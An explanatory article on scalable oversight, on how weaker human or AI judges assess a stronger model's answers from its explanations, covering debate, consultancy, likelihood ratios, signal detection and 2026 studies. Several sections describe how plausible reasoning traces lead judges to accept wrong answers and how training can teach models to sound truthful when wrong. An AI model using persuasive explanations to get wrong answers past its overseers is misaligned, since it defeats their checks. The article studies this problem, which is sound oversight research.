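# Judging a stronger AI model's answers from its explanations

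## What does it mean to judge a stronger model's answer from its explanation?

A capable AI model answers a question and explains its answer. A person or a smaller model that could not find the answer alone must then use the explanation to decide whether the answer is right. This AI safety problem is part of a wider field called *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

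People are already in this position when they ask a chatbot something they cannot look up. The users in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) are in it too. They ask a model in plain language to build the software they want, but lack the expertise to check the result.

### Task, answer, explanation, verdict

The stronger model, which some papers call the consultant or the prover, is given a task, usually a question, and produces an answer and an explanation. The explanation can be any text offered in support of the answer, from pages of visible reasoning to a single quotation. The supervisor, meaning the weaker party, reads both and gives a verdict of accept or reject, which somebody then uses.

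Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, express this judgment in symbols. A model turns a question *q* into reasoning *r* and an answer *a*. A judge *J* returns 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". The verdict is *J*(*q*, *a*) if the judge sees only the question and answer, and *J*(*q*, *a*, *r*) if it also sees the reasoning. The effect of the explanation on the verdict is *J*(*q*, *a*, *r*) − *J*(*q*, *a*).

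To tell from that difference whether the explanation helped, the experimenters also need the ground truth, the known correct answer, which they hide from the judge and use for scoring. When an explanation changes a verdict from reject to accept, the judge has improved if the answer is right, but has made a *false acceptance* if it is wrong. Rejecting a right answer is a *false rejection*.

When a user accepts a wrong answer and acts on it, the harm depends on the action. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a number that makes answers of that kind more or less likely in future, so a wrong verdict also affects later answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false acceptance is the worse error in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection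 only withholds a reward that a good answer had earned.

A supervisor can also critique an answer instead of grading it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model writes a critique and the stronger model revises its answer in response. The idea is that commenting on an answer is often easier than judging it as a whole.

### Why the supervisor needs an explanation at all

A supervisor who could reliably redo the stronger model's work and compare answers would hardly need the stronger model. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3 Flash, which has to judge its solutions, solves 12.5%. If Flash reworked every puzzle, it would mostly be comparing Pro's answers with its own wrong ones.

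A judge often can't tell whether a stronger model's answer is good from the answer alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. When AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, picks a move, nobody can tell whether the move is good without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can do some tasks themselves, so they can show the machine how. They can't do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result once they see it. Irving and colleagues liken these two levels to the complexity classes P and NP, roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. The hardest tasks are those where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation, because the answer is too hard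 to understand or its flaw is too subtle.

A reader can check that 8,633 is 89 times 97 by multiplying, so the claim needs no explanation. Explanations matter when a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right. A good explanation gives them a way to check it.

### An example: leaving a lease early

Suppose a tenant gives a model a forty-page lease and asks whether the lease lets them leave six months into a twelve-month term. The model answers yes. Here are two explanations it might give.

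> Clause 14(b), on page 11, lets the tenant end the lease at any time after the fourth month, on two months' written notice.

> Early exit on reasonable notice is standard practice in residential leases of this kind, and landlords rarely contest it.

The second may well be true, but it is useless to this tenant. The tenant can only decide whether it is convincing, because anything they can find in the lease would be the same if the answer were wrong.

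The first sends the tenant to page 11. If there is no clause 14(b), or if it gives the right of exit to the landlord, the tenant rejects the explanation and has good reason to doubt the answer. An explanation of this sort is *checkable*: the supervisor can confirm it when the answer is right and find the fault when it is wrong. (Some papers say "legible" or "verifiable".)

The model's answer could still be wrong even if the tenant finds the quoted clause in the lease. Clause 22, which the model did not mention, might suspend clause 14(b) during the first year. The quotation lets the tenant check one step in the argument, but not whether something else in the lease changes the answer.

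*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a stricter version of the same idea. Suppose a conference organiser wants to know whether a model's schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule must meet *J* requirements about speakers and rooms, and the organiser picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says in its defence. That minimum is small for a long schedule, but the organiser knows what it is and can raise it with further checks. On this account, merely asking the model to clarify something provides no evidence, though it may suggest what to check next.

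### Kinds of explanation and kinds of supervisor

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes on its way to an answer, can contain information that is missing from the answer. Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when Toyota first came to the United States. It answered 1958, but the right answer was 1957. In its trace, the model noted that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, then chose 1958 as the "commonly accepted" date. A judge who saw only the answer would not have known about this doubt.

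A later justification argues for an answer that has already been chosen. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the models wrote out their thinking and then an argument, and the judge saw only the argument. The tenant's "standard practice" explanation is also a later justification, as is most of what a chatbot writes when a user asks why it gave an answer.

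Quotations let a judge see part of the source behind an argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued about the plot of a short story before a judge who was not allowed to read it. They could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. This prevents arguers from passing off invented quotations as real, but they can still mislead the judge by quoting selectively, since the judge never sees the rest of the story.

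A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof exactly, so the supervisor does not need to follow the argument. Zhang and colleagues note that the formal theorem may still not match the claim the user had in mind, so someone has to read the theorem's statement to check.

None of these has to be *faithful*, meaning a true description of how the model reached its answer. This hardly matters for a quotation, because whether clause 14(b) is on page 11 doesn't depend on how the model found it. It matters more when a supervisor treats a reasoning trace as a record of that process.

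A supervisor may be an expert with five minutes to spare, a careful reader with no training in the subject, or someone who has the training but no access to the documents. Many supervisors are now AI models. Kenton and colleagues used small models in place of people because it was cheaper and faster, and most of the large studies do the same.

Using weaker models in place of human judges is convenient but risky. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the two as judges of debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and found the difference its title describes. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief. People have weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues stress that a check requiring almost no computation from an algorithm can still be too hard for a tired reviewer, so their model accounts for human errors in checking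 as well as bad answers from the AI.

### Where the problem came from

The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed an early form of the question as the *informed oversight* problem, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) included in a list of open research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their example is a system that learns to write novels. It could plagiarise an existing book and disguise the copying, and a human reader might miss it even if the reader were far more intelligent than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Christiano suggested training the system to output a report along with its action. For a novel, the report could list the works the novel borrows from, and the training should reward an informative report even when it leads to the novel being rejected. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows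 what form a report must take to expose an offence that nobody thought of.

Two years later Christiano co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, which adds an opponent to find what the first model left out. In the lease example, the opponent would bring up clause 22. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this was an empirical question, and their only experiment was a toy one, in which two programs argued over an image by revealing a few of its pixels to a classifier.

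Bowman and colleagues based their experiments with people and language models on a design proposed by Ajeya Cotra, called *sandwiching*. The researchers choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts evaluate the results only at the end.

### How researchers study it now

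In the situation that worries people most, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can score the supervisor. Researchers instead use tasks whose answers they know and choose a supervisor who doesn't know them. Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts. Their participants could chat with an unreliable assistant about specialised exam questions, or about a story of some 5,000 words that they had five minutes to deal with. With its help, they did better than either they or the model did alone. In each task, the researchers set aside the results of one participant out of five who had done far too well unaided (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others), because the experiment depends on a gap in ability.

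The gap between the judge and the model can come from information or from skill. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge is not allowed to read the story. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution, a piece of code or a completed grid, but has trouble telling whether the solution works. Findings from one kind of gap do not necessarily apply to the other. A judge who cannot see the text may benefit from an argument only because it reveals some of the text, without getting better at spotting bad arguments. Good studies also have the judge answer without help, to measure how much the judge already knew.

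Three arrangements, or protocols, recur in this research.

In *assigned consultancy*, the researchers tell one model which answer to argue for, and the supervisor judges after hearing only that model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

In *open consultancy*, the model chooses its own answer and argues for it.

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before one supervisor. Elasky and colleagues use a looser form, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic can agree with it.

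A supervisor's accuracy depends heavily on who picks the answer the model argues for. Under assigned consultancy, a supervisor who accepts every answer is right half the time. Under open consultancy, the same supervisor still catches no errors but is right as often as the model, which was 84% of the time in Kenton and colleagues' tasks without a hidden text. Open consultancy is also the closest of the three setups to everyday use, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested human participants in it, with and without additional help.

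### Training on the supervisor's verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turned language models into usable assistants. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences among its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the first model produce many responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model towards the responses that score well. Some developers have an AI model supply the preferences instead of people.

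RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In these tasks, the explanation does not have to convince anyone. Feedback from people or judge models matters most where no such check exists, such as in writing or designing scientific experiments.

Training on feedback of this kind comes close to open consultancy. The model chooses an answer and argues for it, and training reinforces the responses that raters approve. The match is imperfect because raters usually compare two responses, whereas a consultancy judge accepts or rejects one, and raters also reward tone and helpfulness as well as apparent correctness. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, used the assigned kind and described it as a worst-case variant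 of RLHF. A model in ordinary training may be right far more than half the time, but they worried about the questions on which it is wrong and the rater can't tell. On those questions, training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

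## When is an explanation evidence that the answer is right?

A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong answers do. If a model sounds equally truthful when it is right and when it is wrong, a supervisor can't tell whether an answer is right from how truthful the model sounds.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

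Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let *R* mean that the answer is right, *W* that it is wrong, and *E* that the explanation convinces the supervisor. Then

P(*R* | *E*) / P(*W* | *E*) = [P(*R*) / P(*W*)] × [P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | *W*)]

The left side is the odds that the answer is right, given that its explanation convinced the supervisor. The first bracket is the odds before the supervisor saw the explanation. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often explanations for right answers convince the supervisor divided by how often explanations for wrong answers do. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means that a convincing explanation makes the answer less likely to be right.

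The economist Paul Milgrom used the same idea to define news in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He called a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Such a signal leaves a listener's beliefs unchanged, whatever they were to begin with.

If a model is right 80% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before anyone reads the explanation. Suppose its explanations convince the supervisor for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the odds to 6 to 1. Out of 1,000 answers, the supervisor accepts 720 of the 800 right ones and 120 of the 200 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 86% of the time.

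Now suppose the model's explanations become more polished and convince the supervisor to accept 98% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. The supervisor accepts 974 answers, of which 784, or about 80%, are right. The explanations therefore tell the supervisor almost nothing beyond what the model's track record already showed.

If a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and the supervisor is convinced by the explanations for 90% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones, the supervisor accepts 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers are then right.

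How informative a rejection is also depends on the acceptance rates. If the supervisor accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, it rejects 80 of each, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. If it accepts 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, it rejects few answers, and most of those are right.

A supervisor rarely knows these rates, and a wrong guess can greatly distort their estimate of how many accepted answers are wrong. If they think only 10% of wrong answers could convince them, but the true figure is 60%, they will expect one error in every 37 answers they accept when the actual rate is one in seven.

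The likelihood ratio depends on the combination of model, questions and supervisor, so nobody can determine it from a single explanation. A ratio measured on easy questions may not hold for hard ones, and further training can change it.

### Discriminability and the acceptance threshold

A supervisor may accept many wrong answers either because they look just like right ones or because the supervisor accepts nearly everything. Psychologists separate these two causes with *signal detection theory*. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

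Applied to a supervisor, the theory assumes that each answer and its explanation produce a feeling of how well supported the answer is. Right answers feel better supported on average, but some wrong answers feel better supported than some right ones. The supervisor accepts an answer whenever this feeling is stronger than a fixed level, the *acceptance threshold*.

Let *H* be the share of right answers the supervisor accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is the distance from the point midway between the groups to the level at which the supervisor starts accepting:

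*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. A *d′* of 0 means the supervisor cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The supervisor leans toward accepting answers when *c* is negative and toward rejecting them when *c* is positive.

For the supervisor who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the two *z* values are 1.28 and 0.25. *d′* is their difference, 1.03, and *c* is the negative of their average, −0.77.

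| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Accepted answers that are right | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 80% | 0.41 | −1.85 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 97% | 2.56 | 0 |

Stanislaw and Todorov give a way to interpret *d′* as a percentage. If a supervisor saw a right answer and a wrong one side by side and had to choose the right one, a *d′* of 1.03 would mean choosing correctly about 77% of the time. A *d′* of 0.41 would mean 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 2.56 would mean about 97%.

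A supervisor can become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose *d′* stays at 1.03 and the threshold rises from −0.77 to 0. The supervisor now accepts about 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Accepted answers are right 90% of the time instead of 86%, but the supervisor rejects about three in ten right answers. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same effect in juries, where instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt affect jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

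These measures rest on the assumption that the feelings of support follow a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread. If they don't, *d′* will change when only the threshold has moved. Researchers cannot test this assumption with accept-or-reject verdicts. They need graded ratings, such as "probably right" and "definitely right". The bell curve is also a poor description of a check that either passes or fails, like looking for clause 14(b) on page 11 of the lease.

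### Why overall accuracy misleads

When most answers are right, the number of correct verdicts a supervisor gives is a poor measure of whether the supervisor catches errors.

When a model is right 80% of the time, a supervisor who accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones judges 800 of 1,000 answers correctly. A supervisor who accepts 98% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones judges 794 correctly. Their accuracy is almost the same, but the first supervisor catches 40% of the wrong answers and the second catches only 5%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also judge 800 correctly.

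The problem gets worse as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same change in the supervisor raises accuracy from 87.5% to about 93%, because the model makes so few errors for the supervisor to miss.

Trying to maximise accuracy can make a supervisor worse at catching errors. If right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, a supervisor with a *d′* of 1.03 gets the most verdicts right by lowering the threshold for accepting an answer from −0.77 to about −1.35. Accuracy rises from 80% to about 81.5%, but the share of errors caught falls from 40% to 20%. The lower threshold makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm, as Elasky and colleagues argue it does in training, the supervisor should set a higher threshold.

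*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of answers about images. Plausible explanations lowered the judges' average accuracy by less than two percentage points, but lowered their rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the loss in average accuracy.

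Cai and colleagues therefore report the rejection rates for right and wrong answers separately. They also explain why some other summary measures fail. For example, a judge who rejects only two answers, both wrong, gets a perfect score for the share of rejections that are justified, but may have missed nearly every error.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score that doesn't reward raters for accepting every answer. Raters first judge each answer without an explanation. The paper then divides the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The score is the unweighted average of the raters' accuracy in each group once they see the explanations. A rater who accepts everything gets 0.5, even when the model is right 90% of the time.

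Giving the groups equal weight makes it a good measure of whether explanations help. But a user can't judge from this measure alone how far to trust an accepted answer, because that also depends on how often the model is right.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation adds little for supervisors who can already judge the answer. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 19 undergraduates and three small AI models judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. The students were right 84% of the time without the model's justification and 81% with it. When the AI raters had to reply at once, their accuracy rose from 55% without the justification to 85% with it.

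The jump is less impressive than it looks because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many problems that the AI raters got wrong when they answered immediately. With a short scratchpad, the same raters reached 85% without a justification and 91% with one. So the justification mostly replaced reasoning that the raters could have done themselves.

An explanation is most useful when it replaces work the supervisor could not have done. Suppose someone asks whether 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is a prime number, and the model says it is not. A person trying one prime after another would have to test more than ten million before finding a divisor. If the model explains that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, the person can check this with one long multiplication.

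The supervisor could not find the number's factors itself, but it can multiply the two factors given in the explanation and check the result. If the number were prime, no pair of factors greater than 1 would exist, and only an arithmetic mistake could convince the supervisor that the number was composite. Wrong answers therefore almost never pass the check, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. This is true however confident the model sounds, and even if it was trying to deceive.

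A model could instead write that number theorists have long regarded the number as composite, that several independent analyses agree, and that the matter is settled. All of this might be true, but the model could write an equally fluent paragraph claiming that number theorists regard the number as prime. A supervisor who knows no number theory would find the two paragraphs about equally convincing, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

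Expert opinion can be good evidence if the supervisor can confirm what the experts said. If the model names a survey, for example, the supervisor can look it up. The supervisor still won't be certain how often those experts are right, or whether the model left out others who disagree.

Even in arithmetic, there may be a short check for one answer but not for the opposite answer. A layperson can confirm that a number is not prime by multiplying two of its factors, but has no equally simple way to confirm that a number is prime. The tenant has the same difficulty, because no single quotation can show that nothing else in the lease overrides clause 14(b). Researchers in interactive proofs study how far questions and random checks can make up for the lack of a short check.

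A supervisor may also learn something from an explanation it cannot check. If a model tends to hedge when it is wrong, as Qwen3-8B did over the date of Toyota's arrival in the United States, its hedging is evidence that an answer is wrong. But training that rewards confident answers may remove this habit, and the evidence with it. Factors given as proof that a number is not prime don't have this weakness, because no training can make a model find factors of a prime number other than 1 and itself.

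### What economists have worked out about interested advisers

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a closely related situation, in which a *sender* who knows more tries to influence a *receiver* who has to act. Their results depend on whether the sender can say anything at all, hold back facts, or decide which facts anyone finds out.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, considered a sender who can say anything without penalty and a receiver who knows what the sender wants and allows for it. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by acting differently, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. Under their assumptions, the sender can convey more when the two sides want more similar things.

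In a simple example, an adviser knows the chance that a plan will work, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The client wants an accurate estimate, but the adviser wants the client's estimate to be five points too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the client's estimate and the one that side wants. An exact figure from the adviser wouldn't be credible, because the client would correct for the exaggeration and the adviser would then exaggerate more. At best, the adviser can credibly say only whether the chance is below about 13%, between 13% and 47%, or above 47%. If the adviser wants the estimate to be at least 25 points too high, the client can learn nothing from the adviser.

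According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while at the other extreme, a sender whose interests are directly opposed can convey nothing useful.

Statements such as "I am certain" or "experts agree" therefore deserve weight only to the extent that the supervisor has reason to think the model's training rewarded honesty. A model rewarded whenever its answer is accepted, right or wrong, is like an adviser who always wants a higher estimate.

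Crawford and Sobel's receiver understands the sender's motives and fully allows for them, whereas a real supervisor may take confident words at face value. A language model may also differ from their sender, because it need not work out the best thing to say for each question. Its way of writing comes from training, so it may reveal doubts that a calculating sender would have hidden.

Milgrom considered a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the customer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. He proved that this salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Suppose the product could be anything from excellent to terrible. If it is excellent, the salesman proves it. The customer then knows that a salesman who stays silent has something less than excellent, so a salesman with a very good product also does better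 by proving it. The same reasoning applies to a good product, then a fair one, until only a salesman with the worst product gains nothing by disclosing its quality.

A supervisor should insist on claims it can check, and count the lack of them as evidence against the answer. For example, if a tenant asks whether they can leave early, and that right would have to be written in the lease, they should be suspicious of a "yes" that cites no clause.

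But full disclosure depends on the customer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Our tenant can confirm clause 14(b) without suspecting that clause 22 exists. Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the customer should assume that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest one shown. Similarly, a supervisor who reads three quotations from a long document should expect them to be the three that best support the model's answer.

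Two other differences matter. Milgrom's customer decides *how much* to buy, so the salesman earns more from each piece of good news he discloses. A supervisor who only accepts or rejects an answer gives the model no reason to show that its case is strong rather than barely good enough, so the model may not disclose everything. The salesman also knows all the facts, whereas a model may have missed clause 22 itself, in which case the tenant's suspicion can't get the model to disclose it.

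*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats talk with no penalty for lying and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Most model explanations fall between the two, because the supervisor can check some sentences but must take others on trust.

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender instead chooses what to investigate and must then report the result honestly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of the time.

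The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

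The judge would be right in 70 cases out of 100 by acquitting everyone. With the investigation, the judge rightly convicts 30 defendants and rightly acquits 40, so the total is still 70. Evidence can therefore change a rational person's decision twice as often as knowing the truth would, without making them more accurate.

The same reasoning applies to the model that is right 80% of the time. If the supervisor accepts answers with an 80% chance of being right, it will accept everything by default, and a model that only needs acceptance gains nothing from informative explanations. If the supervisor demands 90%, explanations have to help separate right answers from wrong ones. They can accompany every right answer but at most 44% of the wrong ones, or the supervisor will stop accepting. A higher standard therefore improves the explanations the supervisor gets, provided it can tell whether they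 meet that standard.

That condition is hard to satisfy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how often the investigation incriminates innocent people. A supervisor would need to know how often the model's explanations make wrong answers look right, and that rate would have to stay the same. Training fixes a model's habits before a question is asked, somewhat as the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance, but nobody tells the supervisor what those habits are. Tadepalli, who applies the theory to persuasive AI in the blog post *Bayesian Persuasion*, adds that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. Judging one answer requires only two states, right and wrong, but judging advice on a complicated decision requires many more.

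Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other form of communication would benefit the sender more. In their example, a prosecutor therefore couldn't get a rational judge with those beliefs to convict more than 60% of defendants. This limit doesn't apply to a judge who misreads the evidence. If the judge thought that the investigation never incriminated innocent people, the prosecutor could design it to incriminate everyone and win every case.

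## Do explanations help weaker AI judges catch wrong answers?

Usually they don't. In three studies from 2026, explanations made most AI judges more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. A few of the stronger judges became stricter instead. Judges did catch more errors when the explanation included information from another source, such as a fact-checker or the model's other attempts at the same question.

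### Judging answers with and without the reasoning

In April 2026, Tu and colleagues had ten models judge answers, once from only the question and answer and once with the reasoning trace also included. The judges ranged from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without reasoning first. The researchers counted "uncertain" as a rejection.

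In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers, and got only 23.2% right. When the same model judged these answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without the traces and 88.0% with them. The other six judges that Tu and colleagues classed as weak also accepted more answers with the traces, and all seven became less accurate.

In about a third of all cases, Qwen3-8B rejected a wrong answer when it saw the answer alone but accepted it when it saw the trace. One question was who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The trace put the song on the wrong album, then named the wrong woman and gave her a plausible connection to the band. Everything after the first mistake fitted together, so a judge that didn't already know the answer had little basis for rejecting it.

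Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted in the opposite way. It accepted 43.0% of the answers without the traces and 18.8% with them.

But traces from a better model misled Claude too. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of a set of Natural Questions correctly, and Tu and colleagues gave its answers to six judges, including Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. All six accepted far more answers with the traces than without them. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the traces and 87% with them. Tu and colleagues suspect that these traces look well organised and plausible even when they are wrong, though they did not test this.

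In mathematics, the traces raised the judge's overall accuracy but led it to catch fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of a set of problems from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. When it judged its own solutions, its accuracy rose from 75% without the traces to 95% with them, but with the traces it accepted 99% of the answers. It caught 18 of the 30 wrong answers without the traces and only 4 with them.

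Tu and colleagues therefore put together 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems from MATH500, a set of competition questions. Five of the six judges became less accurate when they saw the traces. Qwen3-14B accepted 24 of the 70 wrong answers without the traces and 61 with them. The sixth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 53% to 64% accuracy, mostly because it stopped rejecting right answers.

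The study reports false acceptances as a share of all answers. This table shows them as a share of the wrong answers, so sets with many errors can be compared with sets with few. In each cell, the first figure is without the trace and the second is with it.

| Judge | Answers judged | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Factual, by Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 58% → 33% |
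| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Factual, by Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 76% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Factual, by DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 90% → 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | School arithmetic, by Qwen3-8B | 40% → 87% | 76% → 100% | 75% → 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | Competition problems, half of them wrong | 53% → 84% | 89% → 100% | 68% → 58% |
| GPT-4o | Competition problems, half of them wrong | 1% → 9% | 93% → 89% | 96% → 90% |

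### Did the strong judges get better or only stricter?

Claude's accuracy in judging Qwen3-8B's factual answers rose from 76% to 84%, but this may only mean that Claude became stricter. Because 77% of the answers were wrong, almost any judge would gain accuracy by rejecting more of them, and one that rejected them all would have been right 77% of the time.

Claude became much stricter. With the traces, it rejected 92% of the wrong answers instead of 71%, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones instead of 9%. Its discriminability, *d′*, works out at about 1.9 without the traces and 1.6 with them. The traces also lowered *d′* from 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 1.7 to 1.5 for GPT-4o. The set had only 116 right answers, so drops of this size could be due to chance. Still, none of the three strong judges showed any sign of getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

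One possible reason is that the strong judges found real faults in the traces and counted them against right answers as well as wrong ones. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, so a model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. A judge that rejects every answer with a flawed trace will therefore reject some right answers.

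The same thing happened with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When DeepSeek-V3.1 saw the traces, it accepted fewer of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers. But it also rejected 68% of the right answers, up from 38%, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

Claude's gain in accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. On Qwen3-14B's answers to Natural Questions, its accuracy was 77% with or without the traces. On Qwen3-32B's answers, its accuracy fell from 73% without the traces to 70% with them.

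### Changing only the explanation

Traces from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 differ in many ways, and so do their answers. In October 2026, Cai and colleagues published JUPE ("Judge Under Plausible Explanation"), a benchmark that keeps the answer fixed and changes only the explanation.

The questions are about images: medical scans, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of them and got 96 wrong. The judges then saw each answer alone or with an explanation of 80 to 100 words. Some explanations were the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote with its answer, some were justifications it wrote afterwards, and some were rewrites designed to persuade. The judges always had the image, so they could have checked the explanation against it.

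Without an explanation, the 14 judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers. They rejected 29.7% when shown a justification written afterward and 28.6% when shown the original reasoning. With explanations, they also rejected only about half as many right answers.

The explanations clearly made the judges more lenient, lowering their acceptance threshold, *c*, by about 0.4 on average. Mean discriminability, the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose by less than 0.1. The margin of error ran from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.3, so the explanations might have helped or harmed this ability a little.

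Plausible explanations also led judges to accept some wrong answers they had confidently rejected. Judges could rate an answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. When a judge saw a plausible explanation, it accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

Cai and colleagues also tried easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. They had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to these questions, with persuasive explanations. Knowing the answer protected the judges fairly well but not completely. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without the explanations and about 77% with them.

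Two judges did not become more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and between 63.5% and 67.7% with them. It became stricter by the same small amount when given filler text instead of explanations, so the content of the explanations may have had little effect on its verdicts.

The other, GPT-5.6 Luna, became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its *d′* rose by 0.22 to 0.50. But it had been close to guessing without explanations, and empty filler raised its *d′* by 0.29, so some of its improvement can't have come from the explanations' content. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, explanations made Luna reject slightly fewer wrong answers, as they did for most judges.

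### What the judges respond to

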